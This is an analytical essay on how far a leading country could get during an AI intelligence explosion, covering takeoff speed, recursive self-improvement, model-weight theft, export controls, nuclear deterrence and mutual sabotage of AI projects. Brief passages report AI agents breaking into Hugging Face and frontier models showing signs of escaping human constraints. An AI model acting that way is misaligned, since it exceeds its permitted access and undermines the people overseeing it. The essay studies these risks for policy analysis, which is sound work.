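An assessor should ask how much AI research the best model that outsiders can buy from any company can do, and whether customers can see its reasoning. The rival's compute for reinforcement learning matters as much, because it limits what the rival can build on the copied skills. The assessor should make two estimates of when the rival will reach the trigger capability, one with the best models on sale and one with all of them withdrawn. If the two dates are the same, the assessor has probably ignored distillation. An estimate that assumes the rival's gains rise in proportion to the number of exchanges overstates the effect of distillation, because millions of answers from a badly matched teacher can leave the student no better.

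## How far ahead the first country could get before others catch up

A rival that reaches the trigger capability a year after the leader might be only slightly behind, or too far behind to catch up. Which happens depends on how fast the leader advanced during that year, whether it ran into a limit, and how fast the rival can follow with the chips it has.

### Takeoff speed and the usual lag

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the lag between the leading project and the next one. In past technology races the lag was usually between a few months and a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the United States launched its first satellite less than four months after Sputnik. The leader will almost certainly finish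 before anyone else starts if a takeoff lasts days, but several projects will probably go through it together if it lasts decades. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if a takeoff lasts months or years, and most people now argue about takeoffs in that range.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, doubted that one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought that progress comes from many small improvements in many places, and that these spread across the economy as companies copy each other's methods, hire each other's staff and buy each other's products.

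In the 2019 post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that if progress speeds up everywhere and the lag between projects stays the same in months, each month of lag contains more progress. Once decades' worth of inventions arrive within a few years, a project one year ahead has something like the advantage that a lead of decades used to give. The leader can also read whatever its rivals publish while keeping its own discoveries secret.

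The size of the lead depends mainly on whether leaks speed up along with research. If AI makes both research and copying ten times faster, a six-month lag shrinks to about 18 days and the capability gap stays the same. Kimi K3 is some evidence for Hanson, since Moonshot got within months of the best American models using mostly known ingredients. But the leaders have become more secretive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks it has methods that haven't leaked.

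### Whether research speeds itself up

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI did all AI research and the number of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Chan and colleagues also use this measure.

Suppose that doubling the quality of the software doubles the amount of research the AI gets through. Each doubling then takes

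2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes three months, the next takes 2.1 months, the one after that 1.5 months, and the whole series crowds into about ten months. If r is 1, every doubling takes three months. If r is 0.5, the doublings take 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and the explosion fizzles out.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. In one of their examples, OpenAI found that the computing needed to run the best image-recognition systems fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Eth and Davidson found that software in several areas had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which implies an r above 1. They concluded that the first AI able to do all the research could lead to dramatically better systems within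 months.

Researchers were also getting more chips every year, which weakens this evidence because nobody can be sure how much of the progress came from their own efforts. Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed supply of chips would limit experiments, but they expect better methods to reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

Another reason for doubt is that some methods, such as the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Part of the apparent progress in software may therefore come from more compute, and would disappear if compute stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this inflates measured software progress only slightly, because companies probably measure it over a few months, during which the size of their runs changes little. He is guessing about how they measure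 it, and asks them to publish the data.

If r is above 1, the capability gap can grow very large even between countries with equal numbers of chips. Suppose r is 2 and a rival follows the leader's path three months behind. At month 3 the leader has finished one doubling and the rival none, so the leader's software is twice as good. At month 9 the leader has finished six doublings and the rival two, so the leader's software is 16 times as good, though the lead is still three months.

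### How long each cycle takes

Ord argues that equations of this kind leave out a physical delay. In them, every improvement feeds back into research at once, but an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. The length of this cycle, the generation time, could limit the leader more than the size of each improvement.

Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. If a generation takes three months, a country with a six-month lead gets through two generations in that time, and its AI becomes four times as capable. If a generation takes a week, the country gets through 26, and its AI becomes about 67 million times as capable. The second number isn't meant literally, but it shows why Ord wants frontier laboratories to report their generation times.

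Progress can become infinitely fast, in the mathematical sense, only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks real generation times will hit a minimum well before that. Some feedback loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that manages its own work, but these improve only a small part of the system. Improving the main training process takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades.

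Ord expects that an intelligence explosion would probably begin at the speed of human research, accelerate as machines take over, continue at a fast but steady rate of growth, and then level off. It might level off far below the theoretical limits of intelligence, because the chips, the kind of AI or the available training data can't support anything better. A rival can close the gap once the leader slows down. However, Ord questions whether every intelligence explosion would end at the same level. If the rival has worse chips or data, it could stop at a lower level than the leader and never catch up.

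### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best public evidence of how fast the leader is now improving comes from the evaluator METR, which spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

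The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of handling the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Most of the test tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though it thinks causes other than AI contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because much of the evidence is in the parts Anthropic removed.

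*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's comment thread that began in 2024, offers a less dramatic explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents for that because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's scores show no such jump until late 2025, so perhaps it got the same one-time benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. That would fit the public data well, and it would mean that rivals could get the same benefit by adopting the method and that Anthropic's speed needn't keep increasing. METR's account is still somewhat more credible because its staff saw internal measurements that nostalgebraist could not, but readers must take the cause largely on trust.

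If AI really has doubled Anthropic's overall speed, it must have increased research labour by much more, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall speed. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments isn't growing any faster, labour has to increase by roughly the square of that speedup, or six to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the removed evidence.

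By the same reasoning, for overall progress to go ten times as fast, methods would have to improve about 14 to 19 times as fast, which would take around 200 to 360 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A company could perhaps run that many automated researchers, but Cotra stresses that a tenfold increase in this sense is like every researcher getting ten days' work done in a day, which ten times as many researchers would not achieve.

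AI R&D could keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts fully recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because what happens later depends on returns nobody has observed yet.

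### A toy example

An example with invented numbers shows how the gap changes. One unit is a month of progress at the pace before AI sped anything up, and the trigger capability is at zero. The leader reaches it at month 0, when the rival is six months behind, at −6, and moving at one unit per month.

After the trigger, the leader moves at ten times the ordinary pace for 12 months, then hits a ceiling at 120 months (ten years) of ordinary progress. The rival needs six months to reach the trigger. It has less compute, so it then moves at five times the ordinary pace until it hits the same ceiling. The last two columns show what happens if the rival steals the leader's current model at month 3.

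| Month | Leader | Rival without theft | Gap | Rival with theft | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | −3 | 33 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 12 | 120 | 30 | 90 | 75 | 45 |
| 21 | 120 | 75 | 45 | 120 | 0 |
| 30 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Without theft, the gap grows from 6 to 60 before the rival's own explosion begins. It keeps growing for another six months, because the rival is still improving more slowly than the leader, and peaks at 90 in month 12. The lead in time also grows, from six months to 18, with the rival reaching 120 in month 30. The fixed-target argument is right that the rival has its own explosion and reaches the same ceiling, but the leader has the better system for the year and a half before that happens.

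The theft at month 3 briefly closes the gap completely. The gap then grows to 45 before the leader hits the ceiling, because the leader builds on the same model twice as fast as the rival. The rival catches up at month 21, nine months sooner than it would have without the theft.

Under these assumptions, a later theft saves the rival more time: stealing the current model at month s gets it to the ceiling 6 + s months sooner than no theft would. A theft at month 9 therefore saves 15 months, and the rival catches up at month 15. But the gap reaches 75 before that theft. If the leader could use a gap of that size to shut the rival down, the theft might never happen. In that case the rival would do better to steal at about month 4, which keeps the gap from exceeding about 41.

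A spy with lasting access could do better than either. If the rival stole the newest model every three months from month 3 on, the gap would never again exceed 15, and the rival would have the final model as soon as the leader did.

Changing the ceiling changes the result more than a single theft does:

| Ceiling | Leader arrives | Largest gap without theft | Rival arrives without theft | Rival arrives with theft at month 3 |
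|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Month 6 | 60 | Month 18 | Month 9 |
| 120 | Month 12 | 90 | Month 30 | Month 21 |
| 240 | Month 24 | 150 | Month 54 | Month 45 |
| 600 | Month 60 | 330 | Month 126 | Month 117 |

The theft saves the rival nine months whatever the ceiling. That halves the wait if the ceiling is 60, but the rival still needs almost ten years if it is 600. With no ceiling, the gap would grow by five units a month for as long as both kept going, and the rival would never catch up by its own research.

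The leader's pace is the least certain number here. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about 2. Suppose the leader kept that pace for 12 months while a rival six months behind stayed at pace 1. The gap would grow from 6 to 18, a fifth of the peak in the first example, but the rival would still take until month 30 to reach the leader's month-12 level. An 18-month lead can therefore mean either a very large capability gap or a fairly modest one.

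The example assumes a constant pace, which is too simple. In an intelligence explosion with increasing returns, the leader would make most of its progress near the end, so the gap would grow late and suddenly. The example also assumes that the rival starts using a stolen model the day it gets the file.

### The same weights on fewer chips

If a country steals the leader's model weights, both countries have the same model, but the one with more chips can run more copies of it, let each copy work longer on a problem, and test more of the ideas they produce. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies already get more out of the same AI than ordinary customers do, because they use something like 10,000 times as much compute on it.

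Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally. An automated rival needs chips for both, so a ninth of the chips means about a ninth of the speed. In the toy example, the rival would then move at a pace of 1.1 instead of 5 after the trigger. Without theft, it would reach the ceiling in month 114, more than eight years after the leader. Stealing the model at month 3 would bring that forward only to month 84, so a rival this short of chips would need to keep stealing to stay close.

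But comparing countries exaggerates the gap in compute between projects. Several American companies share the American chips, while the Chinese government could put most of its country's chips into one programme. If the leading American company had two-ninths of American compute, a Chinese programme with all of China's would have half as much as that company, and Pace 5 would be about right. The United States could pool its chips too, which would put the Chinese programme back at a ninth of the leader's compute. The leader's compute should therefore mean the compute available to the leading project, which could change quickly if its government stepped in.

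Training a model takes fewer chips than many outsiders thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. By a rough calculation, 10²⁶ operations would take three months on about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a type introduced in 2022, and several Chinese companies could manage that.

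backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that such small training runs would defeat international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. A reply points out that "most" of the Claude models may not include the strongest ones, such as Mythos and Fable. Even so, a rival with the right methods could probably build a model close to the frontier on a modest number of chips. It would also get nearly the full benefit of methods that work only at scale, if the leader's own runs weren't much larger.

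Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments and, increasingly, many AI researchers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of that work, even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A country with few chips could then copy the leader's last model with fairly little compute but still struggle to invent the next one.

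*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that American companies limit research on capabilities to 15% of their compute, starting in January 2027, and estimates that this would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research before the change, so the limit would cut its research compute by more than three quarters. The estimate is rough, and Larsen and Dean, who want such a limit, warn that a year is probably too short. If the estimate is about right, having fewer chips would slow a rival but would not prevent it from having an intelligence explosion of its own.

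The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have got around the rules on a large scale. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year. Both figures are old, but they suggest that smuggling was then roughly as important a source of AI chips for China as Huawei.

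The chips in the middle estimate would be enough for four training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, if one buyer had them all. They would change the overall balance much less. If smuggling increased China's total compute by half, the American advantage in compute would fall from nine times to six, and the rival's pace in Cotra's model would rise from 1.1 to about 1.7. Export controls can therefore slow a follower considerably even if many chips are smuggled past them.

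Export controls have to limit the rival's chip supply before the intelligence explosion starts. A chip factory takes years to build, so if the explosion lasts 12 months, both countries will do most of their research with chips they already own or have on order. Controls introduced in month 3 would come too late to reduce the rival's stock. If the explosion lasted five years, new factories would matter much more, and so would the chipmaking machines that China can't easily buy.

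### When a temporary lead becomes lasting

In the toy example, the rival eventually catches up because the two countries differ in only one way. In practice, the leader could use its 18-month lead to build factories, power stations and more chips, and still be ahead when the rival's AI was just as good.

RAND's Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, builds an economic model of a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have, and in some versions also in capital. A gap in one of these can widen the others. Better AI is worth using more widely, wide use generates data and experience that improve the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Imitation and the time it takes to build things counteract this feedback. Sytsma calls it a decisive economic advantage when the feedback is stronger and the gaps keep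 widening.

A simplified version with two gaps shows how this happens. Let Q be the gap in the quality of AI and U the gap in its use:

dQ/dt = −aQ + bU

dU/dt = −cU + eQ

The terms a and c measure how fast each gap would close by itself, and b and e measure how strongly each gap widens the other. Both gaps grow in the long run if b × e is greater than a × c. Suppose a and c are 0.2 a year, so that either gap would fade by itself in a few years. If b and e are 0.3, both gaps still end up growing by about 10% a year. An analyst who looked only at how fast rivals copy technology would wrongly predict that the follower catches up.

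Sytsma ran the full model with thousands of combinations of assumptions and found two common results. In one, the follower catches up, and in the other, even a modest early lead grows into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion was enough to produce dominance, but wide use of AI and reinvestment could also produce it more slowly.

The follower benefits most from acting while the gap is still small. Sytsma finds that intervention generally has little effect once an intelligence explosion is driving the gap. A gap that comes from wide use and investment is easier to delay or avoid. This fits the toy example, where the gap grows from 6 to 60 in six months, and most governments take longer than that to pass a law.

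The model assumes that AI can completely replace human workers, works reliably, and stays under control. It also assumes that the feedback stays equally strong over time. These assumptions mostly favour the leader, so the model is better evidence that a lasting lead is possible than that it is likely.

In a 2025 essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson asked whether the leader's economy could outgrow those of all other countries combined. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If its economy doubled every year while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, its share would rise to about 47% after 18 months and 90% after five years. If it grew by 30% a year instead, reaching 90% would take 14 years.

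So a lead of a year and a half probably isn't enough by itself. If the rest of the world then began doubling every year too, the American share would stay at 47%. But if each doubling were faster than the last, a country 18 months ahead on the same path would keep increasing its share. This applies Kokotajlo's argument about the months of a lead to whole economies.

An economy that doubles every year needs an enormous amount of metal, energy and machinery, which better AI would not provide immediately. Much of this would come from abroad, and the sellers would get richer as the leader grew, as Hanson would expect. They could also refuse to sell. The leader might replace these imports using robots, domestic mines and new materials, but developing those would take time, which a rival with a stolen model could use to catch up. The leader therefore looks much less likely to outgrow the rest of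 the world than to be far ahead in AI for a year or two, unless the rival is so short of chips that the lead lasts for most of a decade.

### Checking an estimate of the gap

An assessor should give both projects a starting position, a pace before and after the trigger, a ceiling and an amount of compute, and then work out how large the gap gets and how long it lasts. The assessor should keep these two results separate, because a huge gap that closes quickly poses different dangers from a modest one that lasts a long time. The next step is to change the ceiling, the rival's chips and the date of any theft one at a time. If halving the rival's chips or doubling the ceiling doesn't change the catch-up date, the estimate has left out the most important factors.

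## Whether the leader could stop others, and whether others could stop the leader

A rival can reach the trigger capability only if nobody stops it. A leader that was far ahead for a year or two could use that time to shut down its rivals' programmes. The rivals might expect this and attack the leader's programme first.

### What a leader could do with a temporary gap

| Action | What it would require | What could defeat it |
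|---|---|---|
| Sabotage rival projects by hacking | Repeated access to every serious rival's data centres | Isolated networks, backup copies, programmes the leader hasn't found |
| Keep chips from rivals | Control over chip factories or sales before the explosion starts | Chips that rivals already own, smuggling, rivals' own factories |
| Dictate terms | A threat that the rival believes and a way to check that it has complied | A hidden programme, or a government that would sooner fight |
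| Destroy data centres by force | Weapons that can reach them and protection from retaliation | Nuclear weapons |

Hacking is the cheapest of these options and the easiest to deny, but it mostly delays a rival. The rival can restore a damaged model from a copy, so the leader would have to keep breaking in. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that few cyberattacks have had much effect, even in wars between countries with skilled hackers. ASI might make cyberattacks more effective, but the rival would also have strong AI defending its networks.

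Withholding chips works only if the leader starts early, and American policy has wavered. In December 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would license exports of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the decision by arguing that AI progress had plateaued. Progress in 2026 has refuted that, but the United States can't recall any chips it sold in the meantime.

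A leader can dictate terms only if it can make a serious threat, so much depends on whether it could use force without suffering terrible losses itself.

### The case for a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the main reason, which is that a country with superintelligence could speed up all later military invention, so its rivals would face a series of new weapons. The paper compares a sole holder of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

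Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. It might have, for example, far better drones or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's power and water systems. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or shooting down whatever its enemy fired. Only a strategic monopoly is clearly a decisive strategic advantage, since a leader with subnuclear dominance could still lose its cities in a nuclear attack.

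### Nuclear weapons as protection

A strategic monopoly would be very hard to achieve. Delaney points out that a country can keep its nuclear command systems off any network a hacker could reach. More exotic methods, such as tiny drones that jam missile launchers with small explosions, are unlikely to work everywhere at once. Delaney thinks dozens of warheads could survive, and the country would probably launch them.

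Some arithmetic shows how thorough the leader would have to be. Take a rival with 300 warheads, each with the same independent chance s of surviving the attack and getting through the leader's defences. The chance that none gets through is

(1 − s)³⁰⁰

If the leader stopped 99% of the warheads, three would still get through on average. To be 95% sure of stopping them all, it would have to stop about 99.98%. In practice, warheads would survive in groups, because a submarine the leader failed to find would keep all its missiles. The leader would also have only one attempt, with no realistic test beforehand.

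Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, because so many demanding technical conditions would have to be met at once. However, nuclear weapons protect a rival's survival better than they protect its AI programme. A government is unlikely to start a nuclear war over a corrupted training run. A leader with subnuclear dominance might therefore be able to keep a nuclear-armed rival from ASI through years of deniable sabotage.

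Seeking a strategic monopoly would be dangerous even if the attempt failed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI appears able to locate a country's missiles, whether or not it really can, that country has to worry about losing them in a surprise attack. It may then keep them ready to launch at very short notice, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

### If rivals are only slightly behind

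Much of the case for racing assumes that some level of AI gives its first owner power over everyone with less advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Delaney, think the size of the gap between countries matters more. If successive capability levels are numbered, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29.

The numbers are only labels, and nobody knows how large a gap would put a rival in danger. But by this argument, a rival has to stay close to the leader to be safe and never has to be first. It could stay close enough by repeatedly stealing the leader's newest model, if it also had enough chips.

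The leader also needs time to turn better AI into military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies. That research suggests that military strength depends heavily on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so the leader might design an excellent drone in a week and still need a year or more to build a million of them. An intelligence explosion could put the leader far enough ahead to stop other countries, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

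A leader may also choose not to use an advantage. The forum essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls it implausible that several groups could each hold a decisive advantage at different times without any of them using it to entrench itself. The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt this. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months. Even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, and both got the bomb. The comparison is imperfect because early atomic bombs offered a much less complete victory than some people expect from ASI.

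### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would stop the leader before it got that far. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which any nuclear attack would have led to devastating retaliation. Rivals would have reason to act because a superintelligence would endanger everyone if the leader lost control of it, and would leave them at the leader's mercy if the leader kept control.

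The attacks could escalate gradually. Spies would first find out what the leader was building. Insiders or hackers could then spoil the training data or make chips fail more often. The leader might blame bad luck, because training runs are unpredictable. Open attacks on cooling systems and power plants would come next, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the quieter methods to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities.

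Defending against all of this would be difficult. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The rival could sabotage the site during construction, and insiders would still be a danger afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a government should expect any bid for sole possession of ASI to fail, so it won't try. They don't think the stand-off should last for ever, and they want countries to use the time to agree on inspections and to put data centres far from cities in case of an attack.

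If the theory is right, being first is worth much less than it seems, because the leader would have to either let its rivals keep up or stop short of ASI itself. But the theory has several weaknesses.

An attack on data centres would leave the leader's methods intact. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect algorithms and chips to improve until developers no longer need large, visible sites to advance frontier AI. MAIM could then delay ASI but not prevent it for good. Kaplan disclosed that modest training runs produced most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so this problem may already be fairly serious. An attacker can find a giant data centre by satellite but would struggle to identify the right few tens of thousands of chips among millions. Research that runs many copies of a model still needs far more chips than that, so large data centres remain worthwhile targets.

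Better security could also make the stand-off more dangerous. If the leader's own AI fixed most of the flaws that hackers use, rivals could threaten it only with missiles. A government might then fire at a data centre that it wrongly believed was training a superintelligence. Delaney concludes that, for MAIM to work, laboratories should not aim for the highest security level, because rivals need to see what they are doing and have a way to interfere without bombs. Christiano recommends the opposite, but security that stops China from stealing a model also removes China's best reason to wait.

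It is also unclear what would provoke an attack. Unlike a nuclear strike, AI self-improvement happens gradually, and the leader could add chips a few at a time so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia is probably more careful because it doesn't know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft. A rival could also begin with small attacks to show where its limits were. Deterrence would still fail if the leader's government didn't believe in the danger or if, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, someone hadn't been informed.

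### Demanding a share

A country that can threaten the leader's project could demand a share in it instead of demanding that it stop. This would be blackmail between governments, unlike the blackmail of single employees. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a mild version, in which a country uses the threat of sabotage to insist on inspections. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a stronger version, in which a nuclear power secretly builds ASI, the others find out, and under their threats it agrees to move the work into a joint project that serves all their governments.

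The leader should find it easier to give up a share than to stop. Let sole possession be worth 1 to the leader and having no ASI be worth 0. If the leader refuses the demand, the rival attacks with probability q, which leaves the leader without ASI and costs it a further C. Refusing is then worth (1 − q) − qC on average. The leader does better to stop if

q > 1 / (1 + C)

but it does better to accept a share worth v if

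q > (1 − v) / (1 + C)

With C = 1 and v = 0.5, the leader should stop only if it thinks an attack is more than 50% likely, but it should share if the chance is above 25%. A country can therefore get half of the benefits with a threat half as believable as the one needed to make the leader stop. It also gains more from a share than from making the leader stop, especially if it has little chance of building ASI itself. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it can't compete otherwise. Russia would also have more reason to ask for a share.

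The form of the share matters because the leader could close an account at any time. A careful blackmailer would therefore demand the weights, enough chips to run them, and newer models as they appeared. A joint data centre under international guard would be safer for everyone but would take longer to set up.

The leader could also use token concessions to delay the other countries. In another of the essay's stories, they accept the concessions because they underestimate the danger, and the leader uses the extra months to get a decisive advantage. The essay cites the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which foreign governments first inspected two years after a defector revealed it. During an intelligence explosion, a delay of six months might be enough for the leader to succeed. The blackmailer therefore has to make its threat early, when it is hardest to prove that the leader is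 close to ASI.

State blackmail is the only route to ASI that doesn't require a rival to develop or steal the trigger capability. But only a few countries could make the threat, and each would be gambling on how the leader responded. Blackmail could plausibly bring ASI to a handful of nuclear powers.

### Is the chance of this really 25%?

Delaney has put numbers on MAIM, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He thinks it about 70% likely that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States gets ASI. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives

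0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney calls the three steps "largely independent", but he also says that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard, so the second and third steps affect each other. Multiplying the three probabilities is still correct if each is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened, but estimating them that way is difficult.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the American government would back down if China attacked. China has some idea whether it would, and attacks 80% of the time if the Americans would back down and 30% of the time if they wouldn't. The overall chance of an attack is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as Delaney's figure. But the Americans back down in 80% of the cases where China attacks, which raises the final answer to 34%. The connection could also work the other way. If an attack made Americans so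 angry that the chance of backing down fell to 40%, the final answer would be 17%.

A larger problem is that Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these events slow AI by at least six months, when his second step already includes that delay. On his own numbers, the chance of the delay is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, whether or not the United States then backs down. The 25% is better read as the chance that China attacks successfully and the United States then gives up its bid for sole possession.

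Even that leaves out the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues hope for, in which the threat of sabotage keeps the United States from racing and China never has to attack. Under Delaney's definitions, this would count as a failure of the second step. The chance that fear of sabotage changes the course of AI is therefore probably higher than 25%, though the figure depends on guesses about two governments that have never faced such a decision.

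Delaney doubts that China would attack, partly because China has little need to risk a war if it is confident that it can follow soon after the United States, by its own research or by stealing weights during the intelligence explosion. For that reason, a government that accepts the fixed-target argument will probably wait. If it later finds that its spies have lost access and it has too few chips, it may conclude that it has to attack while it still can. So a leader that closes off the routes for catching up becomes more likely to face sabotage.

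### What Chinese officials and researchers say

These threats depend on what people in Beijing believe. According to *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), several AI experts insisted for a long time that China was not "AGI-pilled", roughly meaning convinced that AI as capable as people is coming and will change everything. By late 2026 that claim was harder to defend.

On November 16, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on governing AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. In it, 青原 (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take the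 phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress, and some may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

The essay does not call for slowing down. Its remedies include safety red lines, early warning systems and cooperation through the United Nations, with room for industry to experiment. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated them in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 钟言 (2026) wrote on the same site, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, that loss of control was a real risk but that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer.

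Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons rivals might attack, and these Chinese writers stress only one, that AI might escape control. The Qiushi essay also criticizes "certain countries" for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, but it does not describe an American superintelligence forcing China to submit. This is some evidence against Delaney's first step, at least for now, but it is not strong, because a government that feared being forced to submit might not want to admit it publicly.

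Zhipu and Tencent talk openly about self-improvement, but the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu was more worried about who would own the technology. In a blog post translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu wrote that he had no choice but to join the "arms race" because other companies would carry on without him. He wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and especially didn't want Anthropic to control it. Liu is one researcher and was not speaking for DeepSeek, but his post shows that fear of a single American company controlling the technology exists there.

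Such fears may extend to the American government even if a private company leads. Patell and Guest cite research on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The military's researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

China may be fairly confident of keeping up. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, 周 (2026) wrote in September that the gap with the United States at the frontier kept narrowing, and listed tests on which Chinese models had beaten American ones. By Delaney's reasoning, China is less likely to attack if its leaders agree with 周 rather than with the more pessimistic executives at Alibaba and Tencent.

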